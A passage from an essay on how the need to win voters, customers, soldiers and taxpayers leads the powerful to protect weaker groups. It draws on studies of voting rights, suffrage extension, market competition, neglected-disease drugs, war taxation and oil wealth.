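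Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports that, in the final version of Cascio and Washington's study, state transfers per person rose by an extra 0.57 percent for each percentage point of Black population, or 16.4 percent overall. By this estimate, a county that was 40 percent Black gained about 17 percent more than one that was 10 percent Black. Nearly three-quarters of such transfers paid for education. Money for a county doesn't necessarily reach its Black residents, but Cascio and Washington also found that more Black teenagers were enrolled in school in the same places.

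The South had no Black governors in this period and few Black state legislators, so most of the politicians who sent the money were white. Some had been committed segregationists. George Wallace of Alabama promised "segregation forever" when he became governor in 1963, but in his 1971 inaugural address he said that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. So many politicians are unlikely to have changed their beliefs just as Black people gained the vote.

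The same study helps explain why a minority's vote protects it better when rival politicians can divide what is at stake. In a yes-or-no vote on segregation, a politician has to take one side, and the smaller group may well lose. But he can divide a road budget among several groups and win votes from each. Some white politicians kept giving segregationist speeches while quietly sending services to Black neighbourhoods.

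*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) examines Brazil's introduction of electronic voting machines in the 1990s, which changed the electorate almost by accident. Paper ballots had required voters to write a candidate's name or number, but 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998, São Paulo voters had 1,265 candidates to choose from for the state legislature alone. Many poorer citizens cast ballots that were blank or that officials could not count. The new machines had a telephone-style keypad, showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters about wrong numbers. The government mainly wanted faster counting, so the change was not a concession from politicians who already planned to do more for the poor.

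In 1998 there were too few voting machines for every municipality, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Municipalities just above and just below this cutoff should otherwise have been similar. Fujiwara found that the machines cut invalid votes in state legislature elections by more than 10 percent of turnout, and that the effect was larger where more people were illiterate.

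He then used the same rule to study state spending. In a state where 70 percent of voters lived in municipalities above the cutoff, those voters switched to machines in 1998 and the other 30 percent switched in 2002. In a state with the opposite proportions, most voters switched in 2002. If the machines affected policy, health spending should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. Spending followed this pattern, and few other explanations would predict such a reversal.

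Brazil's electronic voting machines effectively gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate, which raised state health spending by 34 percent over eight years. The share of uneducated mothers with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of low-weight births fell by 0.5 points. Fujiwara found no such gains among more educated mothers, who were more likely to use private care. The machines also increased the vote for left-wing parties, so part of the effect may have come from electing different politicians rather than from existing ones courting new voters.

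All three studies support Madison's view that dependence on the people is the primary control on government, because policy changed when the electorate changed, without any new check between branches. They provide less evidence about the effects of rivalry, since politicians were already competing for office in some form in each case.

### Why competing elites extend the vote

If voters gain at the expense of non-voters, it is puzzling that they ever extend the vote. War and fear of revolt explain some extensions. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, show that competition within an elite can be enough to cause one.

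Their example has 100 citizens with one coin each, of whom only 50 can vote. The government can take all the coins and either build a sewer worth 3 coins to every citizen or hand the coins out to people it chooses. Two parties want as many votes as possible. The first promises the sewer. The second sees this promise and can offer slightly more than 3 coins each to 33 people, which uses up the money.

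| | 50 citizens vote | All 100 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote that 33 people make up | 66% | 33% |
| The second party's best promise | Coins for 33 voters | The sewer |
| Each of the 33 favoured voters gets | 3 | 3 |
| Each of the other 17 original voters gets | 0 | 3 |
| Each of the other 50 citizens gets | 0 | 3 |

Buying 33 voters wins the election when 50 people can vote but loses it when 100 can, so with the wider electorate both parties promise the sewer. The original voters are at least as well off with the wider electorate, and if they don't know who will be among the favoured 33, they all have a reason to want it. The people without votes have no power in this example. They gain the vote because extending it stops politicians from buying elections within the elite.

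A vote alone is not enough to protect someone either. The 17 unlucky voters get nothing under the narrow franchise, just like the 50 people who can't vote, because the winning party can win without the 17.

The result depends on the government being able to provide a shared service such as a sewer. If it could only hand out money, new voters would mean more people sharing the same amount, and Lizzeri and Persico prove that the elite would unanimously oppose extending the vote. The argument should also weaken when a government can keep a service away from people who can't vote. Southern states could build good schools for white children and poor ones for Black children, so white voters didn't need to share the vote to get good schools.

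Nineteenth-century Britain fits the account reasonably well. Its cities grew quickly and had terrible sanitation. In the 1830s, life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from a peak of 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. That fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that elites were simply buying off the poor. But Lizzeri and Persico don't rule out fear of revolt as an explanation, and they present their own as an addition to it.

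In this account, rivalry among the powerful makes politicians depend on weaker groups, and that dependence later protects those groups. The elite extends the vote for its own reasons, and politicians then have to keep winning over the new voters.

### Protection without votes

Some people have won protection before any party needed their votes. R Street's *Maternal Health, Dissent, and Democracy* describes how women's associations lobbied states for help with maternal health before women could vote. New York had a Bureau of Child Hygiene about a decade before women there gained the vote in 1917. Women already had influence through their organisations, their money and the men in their families. Most Black people in the Deep South still could not vote when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. Protest, northern Black voters and the sympathy of many white voters helped bring it about. Politicians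 needed the support of some of these people, but that need does not fully explain the part sympathy played.

Courts are a harder case for the claim that the powerful protect only those they depend on. In the 1940s, Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States were a small, widely disliked group that generally did not vote, so no party could gain much by seeking their support. The Supreme Court justices did not need them either, yet in 1943 the Court ruled that public schools could not force Witnesses' children to salute the flag. Madison had noted that judges who hold office permanently soon lose any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them, and this independence allows them to protect an unpopular group.

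Courts that are independent of voters can protect a minority, but they can also side with the majority against it. In *Federalist 51*, Madison considered protecting minorities through a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king, and called this "a precarious security" because that power might side with the majority. His warning applies to courts as well. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could require Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, a decision it reversed in 1943. In 1903 it refused to order Alabama to register Black voters and told them to seek relief from the state or from the political branches of the federal government, though without votes they had little means of getting it.

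Judges also rely on other people to carry out their rulings. Cascio and Washington describe how the Supreme Court struck down two devices for excluding Black voters. In 1915 it rejected a clause that exempted people from literacy tests if their ancestors could vote, and in 1944 it rejected all-white primaries. Southern states responded by making their literacy tests harder.

One theory of why elected politicians so often obey courts is that parties that expect to lose office someday want independent judges to protect them when they do. If so, rivalry between parties could help people whom neither party needs, because judges who are free to protect the opposition are also free to protect a small religious group. It would do less for people whom both parties were content to exclude, such as Black southerners for most of the period between 1890 and 1965.

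## Markets: competition for customers, and who counts as one

Firms need customers' money much as parties need votes. But every voter has one vote, while some customers have a great deal of money and others have almost none.

### Two bakers

Suppose a town has one baker, who can make a loaf for $2. A hundred people want one loaf each, and the most they can pay ranges evenly from nothing to $10. The baker does best by charging $6. He sells 40 loaves at a profit of $4 each, or $160 in total. At $5 he would sell 50 loaves and at $7 only 30, but his profit would be $150 either way.

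A second baker opens across the street with the same bread and the same costs. If both charge $6, they share the customers and make $80 each. If the second baker charges $5.90 instead, everyone goes to her, and she makes just under $160 from 41 loaves. The first baker now sells nothing, so he cuts his price to $5.80, and she answers with $5.70. The cuts continue until the price reaches $2. A baker who charges less than that loses money on every loaf, and one who charges more sells none. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

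The 40 people who already bought bread now save $4 each, or $160. Another 40 can afford a loaf for the first time, and they gain $2 each on average, or $80. So customers gain $240 from the second baker's arrival, while the first baker loses $160.

Real prices seldom fall all the way to cost. For that to happen, customers must know both prices and see no difference between the loaves, and each baker must have an oven big enough to supply the whole town. If each could bake only 30 loaves, a price of $2 would leave 20 willing buyers without bread, so either baker could charge more and still sell out. The bakers must also keep undercutting each other, even though both would earn more if they stopped.

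Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their kindness. Suppose a town's only baker charges $6 for a loaf, and a customer who would pay up to $10 buys it, gaining $4. If a second baker opens and sells the same loaf for $2, the first has to match that price to keep her as a customer, and her gain rises to $8. Self-interest was enough to make the first baker serve her, but he lowered his price because she could buy elsewhere.

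### People who can't pay

Twenty of the hundred people still have no bread, because they can't pay $2. Some of them may be hungrier than anyone in the queue. Neither baker loses anything by ignoring them, and ten more bakers with the same costs would ignore them too.

Something similar happens with medicines for neglected tropical diseases (NTDs), a group of about 20 illnesses, mostly parasitic, that affect more than a billion people, most of them poor. One is sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread and which almost always kills without treatment. In the late 1990s, doctors still relied on an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) recounts that the manufacturer of a safer drug had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit. The manufacturer did not need the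 patients, so by Emerson's rule their desperate need for the manufacturer only made them weaker.

The number of patients doesn't explain this neglect. According to *Profits First, Health Second*, drug companies spent $580 million on research into neglected diseases in 2021, or 58 cents for each of the billion people with a neglected tropical disease. They spent $35.3 billion on rare diseases, or about $100 per patient, although rare diseases affect fewer than half as many people. The 58 cents overstates spending on neglected tropical diseases, since the money also covered HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. But American and European laws give companies special incentives to work on rare diseases, so the patients' wealth can't explain the whole gap.

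Few new drugs have come out of this research. Regulators in the United States and the European Union registered 850 new medicines between 2000 and 2011. Of these, 37 were for neglected diseases in the broad sense, according to *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*. Only five were for neglected tropical diseases proper, and all five were existing drugs with a new use or formulation, according to *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases*.

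The US Food and Drug Administration has approved 13 new medicines for neglected tropical diseases, malaria and tuberculosis since 2008, according to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*. It approved an average of 43 new drugs a year for all conditions in the decade to 2022, according to *A year in pharmacology*. Some well-known figures exaggerate how few drugs are developed for neglected diseases. A recount in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases* found 32 new drugs for tropical diseases and tuberculosis between 1975 and 1999, twice the often-quoted count of 16.

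Most of the money for this research comes from funders who don't expect to sell anything. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts total funding for neglected-disease research at $4.17 billion in 2023. Governments provided 63 percent and philanthropists, mainly the Gates Foundation, provided $929 million, which leaves about a seventh from companies. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received 80 percent of the money meant for particular diseases, while trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, received none. Total funding fell by nearly $97 million more in 2024, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026).

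Companies have recently put much more money into drugs for dengue, a mosquito-borne fever. Impact Global Health attributes the increase to climate change, which has made a disease companies used to overlook seem less remote. People in the tropics needed a dengue drug just as badly before, so their need probably doesn't explain the increase.

Governments can try to make poor patients worth competing for. When a company gets a product for a tropical disease approved, the FDA can reward it with a voucher for faster review of another drug. The company can use the voucher on a more profitable drug or sell it. The results are modest, since for 18 of the 27 eligible diseases and conditions listed in *The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulatory response*, no product had earned a voucher.

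Even so, people with NTDs are much better off than they were. By June 2026, 63 countries had eliminated at least one NTD, according to WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026). The number of people who need treatment or prevention fell by 36 percent between 2010 and 2024, to 1.41 billion, and sleeping sickness cases have fallen by 98 percent since 1999, according to allAfrica (2026). In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered a single-dose cure for sleeping sickness. The drug company Sanofi developed it with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit that has produced 14 new or improved treatments since 2003, according to DNDi's *Briefing note for the 79th Session of the World Health Assembly* (2026). Drug companies have pledged to donate 28 billion units of medicine between 2021 and 2030, according to Speak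 Up Africa's *Guide de Messaging Mondial NTD 2026* (2026).

This progress counts against any claim that the powerful help only those they need. Most of it depended on public money, charity and donated drugs, so it fits better with the view that moral concern protects the weak. But patients have no power over the donors. Official aid for NTDs fell by 41 percent between 2018 and 2023, according to ReliefWeb, a UN information service.

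### Prices that customers don't see

A customer with money can still do badly if she can't judge what she is buying, and competition may make this worse. At $2 a loaf, a baker earns nothing from a customer, so he gives up no profit if she stops coming back. If he can save 30 cents by secretly mixing chalk into the flour, he has the same reason to cheat her as a shop has to cheat a passing tourist.

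Prices can mislead customers too. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why competing firms may all hide the price of extras, such as printer ink or bank penalties, even when they could advertise it for free.

Their main example is a hotel that spends $100 to provide each room and nothing to provide extras such as parking and room service. Some guests don't think about the extras when they book, and end up paying $20 for them. Other guests expect the charges and get around them, perhaps by walking to a restaurant, an inconvenience they would pay up to $10 to avoid.

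Suppose six guests in ten overlook the extras. Ten rooms cost the hotel $1,000, and the six inattentive guests together bring in $120 beyond the room price. Competition therefore pushes the room price down to $88, where the hotel breaks even. A rival hotel could include everything in one price of $100.

| | Hotel with hidden extras | Hotel with one price |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | $88 | $100 |
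| Full cost to a guest who overlooks the extras | $108 | $100 |
| Full cost to a guest who avoids the extras | $98, including $10 of inconvenience | $100 |

The honest hotel, which charges one price, attracts nobody. Inattentive guests compare its $100 with the other hotel's $88 and choose the other hotel. If the honest hotel advertises a warning about the extras, guests learn to avoid them, compare $100 with $98, and still choose the other hotel. The advertisement helps the guests and hurts the other hotel, but it doesn't bring the honest hotel any business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

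Hidden prices survive only if enough people overlook them. If only three guests in ten overlooked them, competition would lower the room price only to $94. An informed guest would then face a full cost of $104 and would prefer the honest hotel. In general, firms hide the extra charge when the share of inattentive customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the highest extra charge firms can get away with. Here that threshold is 10/20, or one half. In this model, a law that capped the extras at $12 would raise the threshold to 10/12, so hotels would do better to charge openly even if six guests in ten were inattentive.

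The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that firms would compete such pricing away by telling customers about it. If the model is right, he was correct about markets where most customers pay attention and wrong about the rest. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers often pay little attention. In one survey, only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the printer, though the ink can cost ten times as much as the machine. Half the people in a British survey had no information about their own bank's fees. These surveys show that customers overlook prices, but not that the curse of debiasing keeps firms quiet.

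Customers do learn to avoid fees. Gabaix and Laibson cite research showing that people pay less in bank fees the longer they have had their account. But new customers keep arriving, experienced ones forget, and banks invent new fees.

The inattentive guest overpays by $8 because she can't refuse a price she doesn't know about, even though she seems to have everything a weak party needs, since hotels want her money and she is free to stay elsewhere. The hotel doesn't profit from her mistake. The $48 that six such guests lose funds cheaper rooms for the four attentive guests, who together spend $40 worth of effort avoiding the extras. Rivalry between the hotels lowers the room price, which guests compare, but not the price of the extras.

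### Users who aren't the customer

Many people use things that somebody else pays for, such as free video sites, where advertisers pay for viewers' attention. Suppose an extra minute of adverts per hour would bring in $1,000 a day and drive away viewers worth $600 a day in other advertising. The site adds the minute, even if the viewers would have paid $5,000 between them to avoid it. If a rival site with fewer adverts would draw away viewers worth $1,200 a day, the site leaves the minute out. So viewers have some power because they can leave, but their annoyance matters to the site only when it costs advertising money.

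Users who can't leave are in a worse position. In the United States, phone companies have long competed for contracts with jails partly by offering the jail a share of what callers pay. A company that offers 50 percent can beat one that offers 40 percent, and it can recover the difference by charging more for calls. Prisoners and their families pay those charges, but the jail chooses the company, so more competition can make calls more expensive.

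Patients with neglected diseases also depend on someone else to pay. Non-profit developers such as DNDi compete for grants, so they have to satisfy donors first. Anderson reports that at a 2026 summit in Berlin, a senior official at Germany's research ministry called these developers an excellent deal but warned that funders could no longer guarantee their survival. The Gates Foundation, by far the developers' largest backer, cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024, and DNDi cut its research spending by 23 percent in 2025. The patients had no part in these decisions and had nothing they could withhold in response.

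### The bakers' neighbours

A sale can affect people who take no part in it. Suppose the smoke from baking each loaf does 50 cents of harm to the neighbours, and a cleaner oven would prevent it for 20 cents a loaf. Without that oven, a single baker who sells 40 loaves at $6 does $20 of harm. Two competing bakers who together sell 80 loaves at $2 do $40 of harm, so their rivalry helps customers but leaves the neighbours worse off.

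Rivalry also makes the smoke harder to stop. A baker who buys the cleaner oven has to charge $2.20, so he loses every customer to the rival who doesn't buy one. When there was only one baker, he could have paid for it with $8 of his $160 profit, though he had no commercial reason to. A law that makes both bakers buy the oven solves the problem, because neither can then undercut the other by polluting. Farmers who compete on cost face similar pressure over how they treat their animals.

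### Benefits that reach people nobody courted

Defenders of markets can fairly object that all these examples hold the cost of bread fixed. Suppose one baker finds a way to make a loaf for $1. He can charge $1.99, take every customer, and keep 99 cents a loaf until the other baker copies him. The price then falls to $1, and ten of the 20 people who had no bread can afford it, though neither baker was trying to reach them.

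Competition among generic drug makers helped cut the price of HIV treatment by about 99 percent. In 2000, a year of combination therapy cost more than $10,000 at brand-name prices, far beyond what most Africans with HIV could pay. In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350. Other generic makers competed with it, and by about 2010 the cheapest combinations cost less than $100 a year. This competition was possible partly because Indian patent law at the time let companies copy the drugs, which other companies had developed mainly for patients in rich countries. Many patients couldn't pay even $100 a year, so governments and foreign donors bought most of the medicine for them.

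Some treatments for NTDs began as products for farm animals, whose owners could pay. Merck developed ivermectin for livestock, found that it also worked against river blindness in people, and has donated it to treat that disease since 1987. *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases* notes that adapting a veterinary drug for people is much cheaper than developing a new one, because regulators require very similar safety studies for animal and human drugs. Human Progress quotes a WHO estimate that 867 million people received treatment for at least one NTD in 2023, many of them with donated medicines. That figure measures how widely the drugs are used, but not how much of that use is due to competition rather than to donors and health ministries.

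Competition made it much cheaper to help people with HIV and river blindness, but they still depended on someone wanting to help. The safer drug for sleeping sickness existed in 1995, but its manufacturer stopped making it. Patients got a secure supply again in 2001, after the charity Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for it and another company began selling the same compound to women in rich countries as a cream for unwanted facial hair.

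## States that needed soldiers and taxpayers

Several scholars argue that centuries of war between kings helped ordinary Europeans gain courts, parliaments and eventually votes, even though the wars also destroyed crops, spread disease and killed commoners. Unlike a baker, who has to persuade people to hand over their money, a king could send soldiers to collect it. But rulers at war needed so much money and so many men that the people who supplied them could sometimes demand something in return.

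### From war to taxes to concessions

In the classic account, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) compared European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. In an example he borrowed from the economic historian Frederic Lane, a prince spends 50 million pounds on an army that keeps foreign enemies out and his own subjects obedient. He collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the other 25 million as profit. If he were a baker, a rival would compete that profit away by charging less, but Lane thought that competition in violence usually raised costs because a prince has to match the bigger army a rival builds.

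In Tilly's account, a lord beats his neighbours and gains control of a large territory. To keep it he needs men, weapons, food, transport and money, which he takes from the people who live there. Local lords have their own soldiers and could turn against him, so he disarms them or buys them off. He then sets up tax offices, courts and police to collect what he needs. He can't avoid this by fighting less, because states that put little effort into war were likely to disappear.

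All this makes the ruler stronger, but it also makes him depend on people who can let him down. No European king before the French Revolution could pay enough officials to reach every village, so he needed landlords to govern for him and merchants to lend to him. In 1522, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1715 the royal debt was about 3 billion francs, or eighteen years of revenue. The crown's failure to pay interest on its bonds helped turn wealthy Parisians against it during the Fronde, a mid-seventeenth-century civil war.

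Poorer people had little to lend, but they could riot or refuse to pay taxes. Where they resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies, which then limited what they could do in the next war. In this account, villages that paid without resisting won no concessions. Commoners also did better when they had powerful allies. Several rebellions under the Tudors changed English institutions less than the revolt against Charles I, which many of the gentry joined.

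Tilly warned that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read as a hypothesis about the order of events.

### Money first, then men

Tilly's bargains mostly concern taxes. In 2016 the political scientists Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argued in *Forged Through Fire* that the kind of army a ruler needed determined who could bargain with him. NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* summarises the sequence. Medieval armies relied on heavy cavalry, which needed few peasants, so power stayed with the aristocracy. Gunpowder weapons required large numbers of infantry, and elites had to concede some rights to get them. Mass armies, which began to appear in the eighteenth century, needed the lower classes in general to take part.

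For a long time, though, kings could hire their soldiers, so people with money had the most leverage. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth think modern democracy appeared where rulers needed both money and manpower, so that the poor got the vote and the rich got secure property.

They add, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017), that this happened only in a "Goldilocks zone", where the country already had a capable administration and its wars were terrible but manageable if everyone took part. This condition makes the theory more believable, since many war-torn countries never became democracies. It also makes the theory harder to test, because few countries meet the condition and the authors already knew how those countries had turned out.

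In a smaller example, the American army began actively recruiting Black soldiers only midway through the Second World War, when it was extremely short of men. Even so, most Black southerners could not vote for another twenty years.

### Conscripting wealth

Taxes allow a more precise test because governments record the rates. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) compiles top income tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. No top rate exceeded 10 percent before 1914, according to Scheve in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* (Stanford News Service). Top rates then passed 70 percent in countries that mobilised for the First World War, and 90 percent in some countries during the Second.

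Taxes rose for everyone, but by different proportions. The table shows the share of income that people in the United Kingdom paid in all taxes combined.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% |

The share roughly doubled for someone with an income of £100 and rose sixfold for someone with £50,000. It was still high for the highest incomes in 1937, nearly twenty years after the war.

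Across all 20 countries, Scheve and Stasavage found that mobilising for a mass war raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote had no clear effect. They had found the same pattern for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012). The finding on voting is in some tension with the evidence that new voters got more spending on health and schools, though a government can spend more on poor people without taxing rich people at a much higher rate.

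Competitive elections did seem to matter once a war had started. In one version of the analysis, mass mobilisation was associated with a rise of about 24 points in countries that had them and about 1 point elsewhere. In a second version, the rises were 16 and 11 points, a gap that could be due to chance. All these governments needed soldiers, so if the larger gap is real, that need helped people much less where they couldn't vote their rulers out.

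Scheve and Stasavage explain the war effect by fairness rather than bargaining. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* they argue that a state treats people unequally when it conscripts young men but not capital, while factory owners profit from war orders, and that a tax on the rich can partly make up for this. Many voters who normally prefer one tax rate for everyone will accept this argument.

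Canada followed this pattern closely. Its finance minister rejected an income tax as late as April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, and labour unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth". The government introduced an income tax in July. Both main parties told voters in that autumn's election that wealth must be conscripted too. The fairness argument may have persuaded people, but the parties were also competing for the votes of soldiers' families.

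Scheve and Stasavage argue against the simpler explanation that governments needed money and the rich had it, because the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, tests the question within Britain, where war debt weighed on the whole country equally but some places lost many more men than others. He mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead. Between 1918 and 1935, Labour and other left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote for each extra percentage point of a constituency's conscripts who had died. Members of Parliament for places with many dead were also more likely to support progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed such taxes.

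This looks like politicians responding to voters they were afraid of losing, though Tchaouchev doesn't rule out that debt mattered too. He also cites research on Germany, where support for the extreme right was higher in places with more war deaths, so grief and anger don't reliably lead to demands for redistribution.

Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when the rich lack the resources to prevent it. The top tax rate can also be a misleading measure of progressivity. Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté, in *Income Taxes and Redistribution in the Early Twentieth Century*, calculated what people at every income level owed in Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that income tax became more progressive during the First World War but less so during the Second, even though it raised more money.

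### Railways and missiles

If mass armies gave commoners leverage, it matters why states wanted them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concludes that the railway was the main cause of mass armies.

Soldiers can walk to a battle, but someone has to carry their food and ammunition. Before railways, most armies lived off the land they crossed. Napoleon moved fast partly because his men would have starved if they stayed in one place. An army of a million would have eaten everything within reach in days. Trains could bring food to an army that size, and generals could command it by telegraph.

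| Century | Average army of a great power at war | Share of population under arms |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. After that, wartime armies averaged about 2 million more men, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. Onorato and colleagues found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the nation in arms. Railways also changed who served. States had long let men with money buy their way out of service, and most great powers ended these exemptions only in the late nineteenth century or later, when they wanted millions of soldiers.

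Around 1970, cruise missiles and other guided weapons made it possible to hit distant targets precisely, and huge armies became less useful. The share of the population under arms fell by about 2 percentage points, almost back to where it had been before 1859. The evidence for this second change is weaker because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Leaving out both world wars also changes the railway estimates noticeably.

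Ferejohn worries that robots and professional armies make ordinary people less important to defence, and that democracy may wither as a result. Scheve likewise doesn't expect the top tax rates of the mid-twentieth century to return. But the war in Ukraine suggests that it is too early to dismiss large armies. Both sides have used enormous numbers of drones since 2022 and still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. When Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The government then relied mostly on large signing bonuses to attract recruits, and conceded no political power.

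### Armies without concessions

Prussia had one of the earliest systems of conscription and made it nearly universal in 1813 to fight Napoleon. In May 1815, with Napoleon back in France, the king promised his subjects a constitution and a national assembly. Napoleon lost at Waterloo the next month, and the king never kept the promise. Prussians got a constitution only after the revolution of 1848. Its voting system grouped men by how much tax they paid, so the votes of the richest 5 percent or so counted as much as those of the poorest 80 percent.

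Prussian commoners did gain some rights. The state began to abolish serfdom in 1807, after a crushing defeat by Napoleon, and from 1871 every German man could vote for a national parliament. But that parliament could not dismiss the government, and the Prussian crown kept control of the army and the ministers.

Tilly's essay suggests how Prussia managed this. It had a small population but wanted an army to match those of much larger neighbours, so it built an immense bureaucracy to support one. Officials who can list every young man in a district can also find those who don't report for service. The king's need for soldiers therefore helped create the bureaucracy that made it dangerous to refuse service.

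The Soviet Union went much further. About 34 million people served in its forces during the Second World War. Military courts sentenced more than 150,000 soldiers to death, and an order of August 1941 allowed the arrest of deserting officers' families. In the citizen's game, the government's need for soldiers was enormous, but refusing was far worse for citizens than obeying.

Soviet citizens fought partly because they were forced to, but also because the German invaders were murdering civilians on a vast scale. Claremont Review of Books notes that communist Russia also raised its armies through promises and national pride. During the war, the government let churches reopen and overlooked peasants who took extra land for their private plots, and many peasants hoped that victory would bring an end to collective farms. In September 1946 the government ordered them to give the land back. The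 concessions lasted about as long as the emergency because the peasants had no way to hold the government to them afterwards.

### The threat of revolt

Commoners may also gain power because they can do harm, even if no one needs their help. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave poor people the vote to prevent revolution.

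They argue that elites couldn't have kept power by handing out money instead of the vote, because nobody would have trusted them to go on paying. Suppose that poor families are organised and angry this year but won't be next year. A revolt would bring each family 5 coins a year for ten years and cost it 10 coins in the fighting, so it is worth 40. The elite can afford to pay each family 8 coins a year, which would be worth 80 over ten years. But the elite has no reason to continue once the danger has passed, so a family can count on only the first 8 and would do better to revolt. A vote might be worth only 4.5 coins a year, but politicians will still want it next year. Over ten years it is worth 45, which is enough to keep the peace.

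Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the Reform Act of 1832, telling Parliament that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Blattman's lecture slides, *Order & Violence*, describe how elites facing such a threat admit only as many people as they must to defuse it. After the 1832 reform, only about one British man in seven could vote. Elites may instead use soldiers to crush the revolt if they expect to lose less that way than through reform.

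The threat of revolt is a different source of leverage from being needed. If we counted the elite as "needing" the poor not to revolt, the powerful would depend on anyone who can throw a stone, and the claim that need protects people would lose most of its content. People can also lose one source of leverage and keep the other. Guided missiles can replace infantrymen, for example, but those men can still riot in the capital.

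When a state has a mass army of commoners, it is hard to tell whether its rulers extended the vote because they needed the soldiers or because they feared them. Britain gave the vote to all adult men in 1918, when it had millions of trained soldiers to bring home and the Russian Revolution was a few months old. Women's votes fit neither explanation neatly. The same law gave the vote only to women over 30, although many of the women who had made the country's artillery shells were younger and had to wait until 1928.

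Events in Prussia favour Acemoglu and Robinson, because the state's wartime needs led only to a promise of voting reform, and it took a revolt to bring the reform about. In April 1917, the Kaiser promised to change the unequal voting system once the war was over. The Prussian lower house voted down equal suffrage in May 1918, while millions of men were still at the front. That autumn, sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle, their mutiny spread to the cities, and the monarchy fell in November. The new government gave every adult an equal vote within days.

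### When oil replaces taxes

A government that gets its income from oil has less reason to bargain with taxpayers. Saudi Arabia does not tax its citizens' wages and has no elected national parliament, and according to the theory of the "resource curse", these facts are connected. Oil money may let a ruler buy support with jobs and subsidies, fund a large police force, and keep taxes low, which gives people less cause to demand a say.

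Oil made Kuwait's rulers less dependent on its merchants. Around 1910 the ruler imposed new taxes to pay for military campaigns, and several of the leading pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain in protest. He depended on the pearl trade, so he cancelled the taxes and asked them to return. After oil exports began in 1946, according to the political scientist Jill Crystal, the ruling family gave the merchants a generous share of the money, and the merchants largely gave up their claim to a role in government. Even with oil revenue, Kuwait elected a parliament in 1963, one of the most assertive in the Gulf.

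Michael Ross provided the first widely cited statistical test in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even among countries with similar incomes. The pattern held outside the Middle East, and he found a similar one for other minerals.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can't separate the effect of oil from the effects of everything else about a country. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were not democracies before anyone found oil there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They also compared resource producers with neighbours that had few resources. They found no general resource curse, and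 in some tests resources were associated with slightly more democracy.

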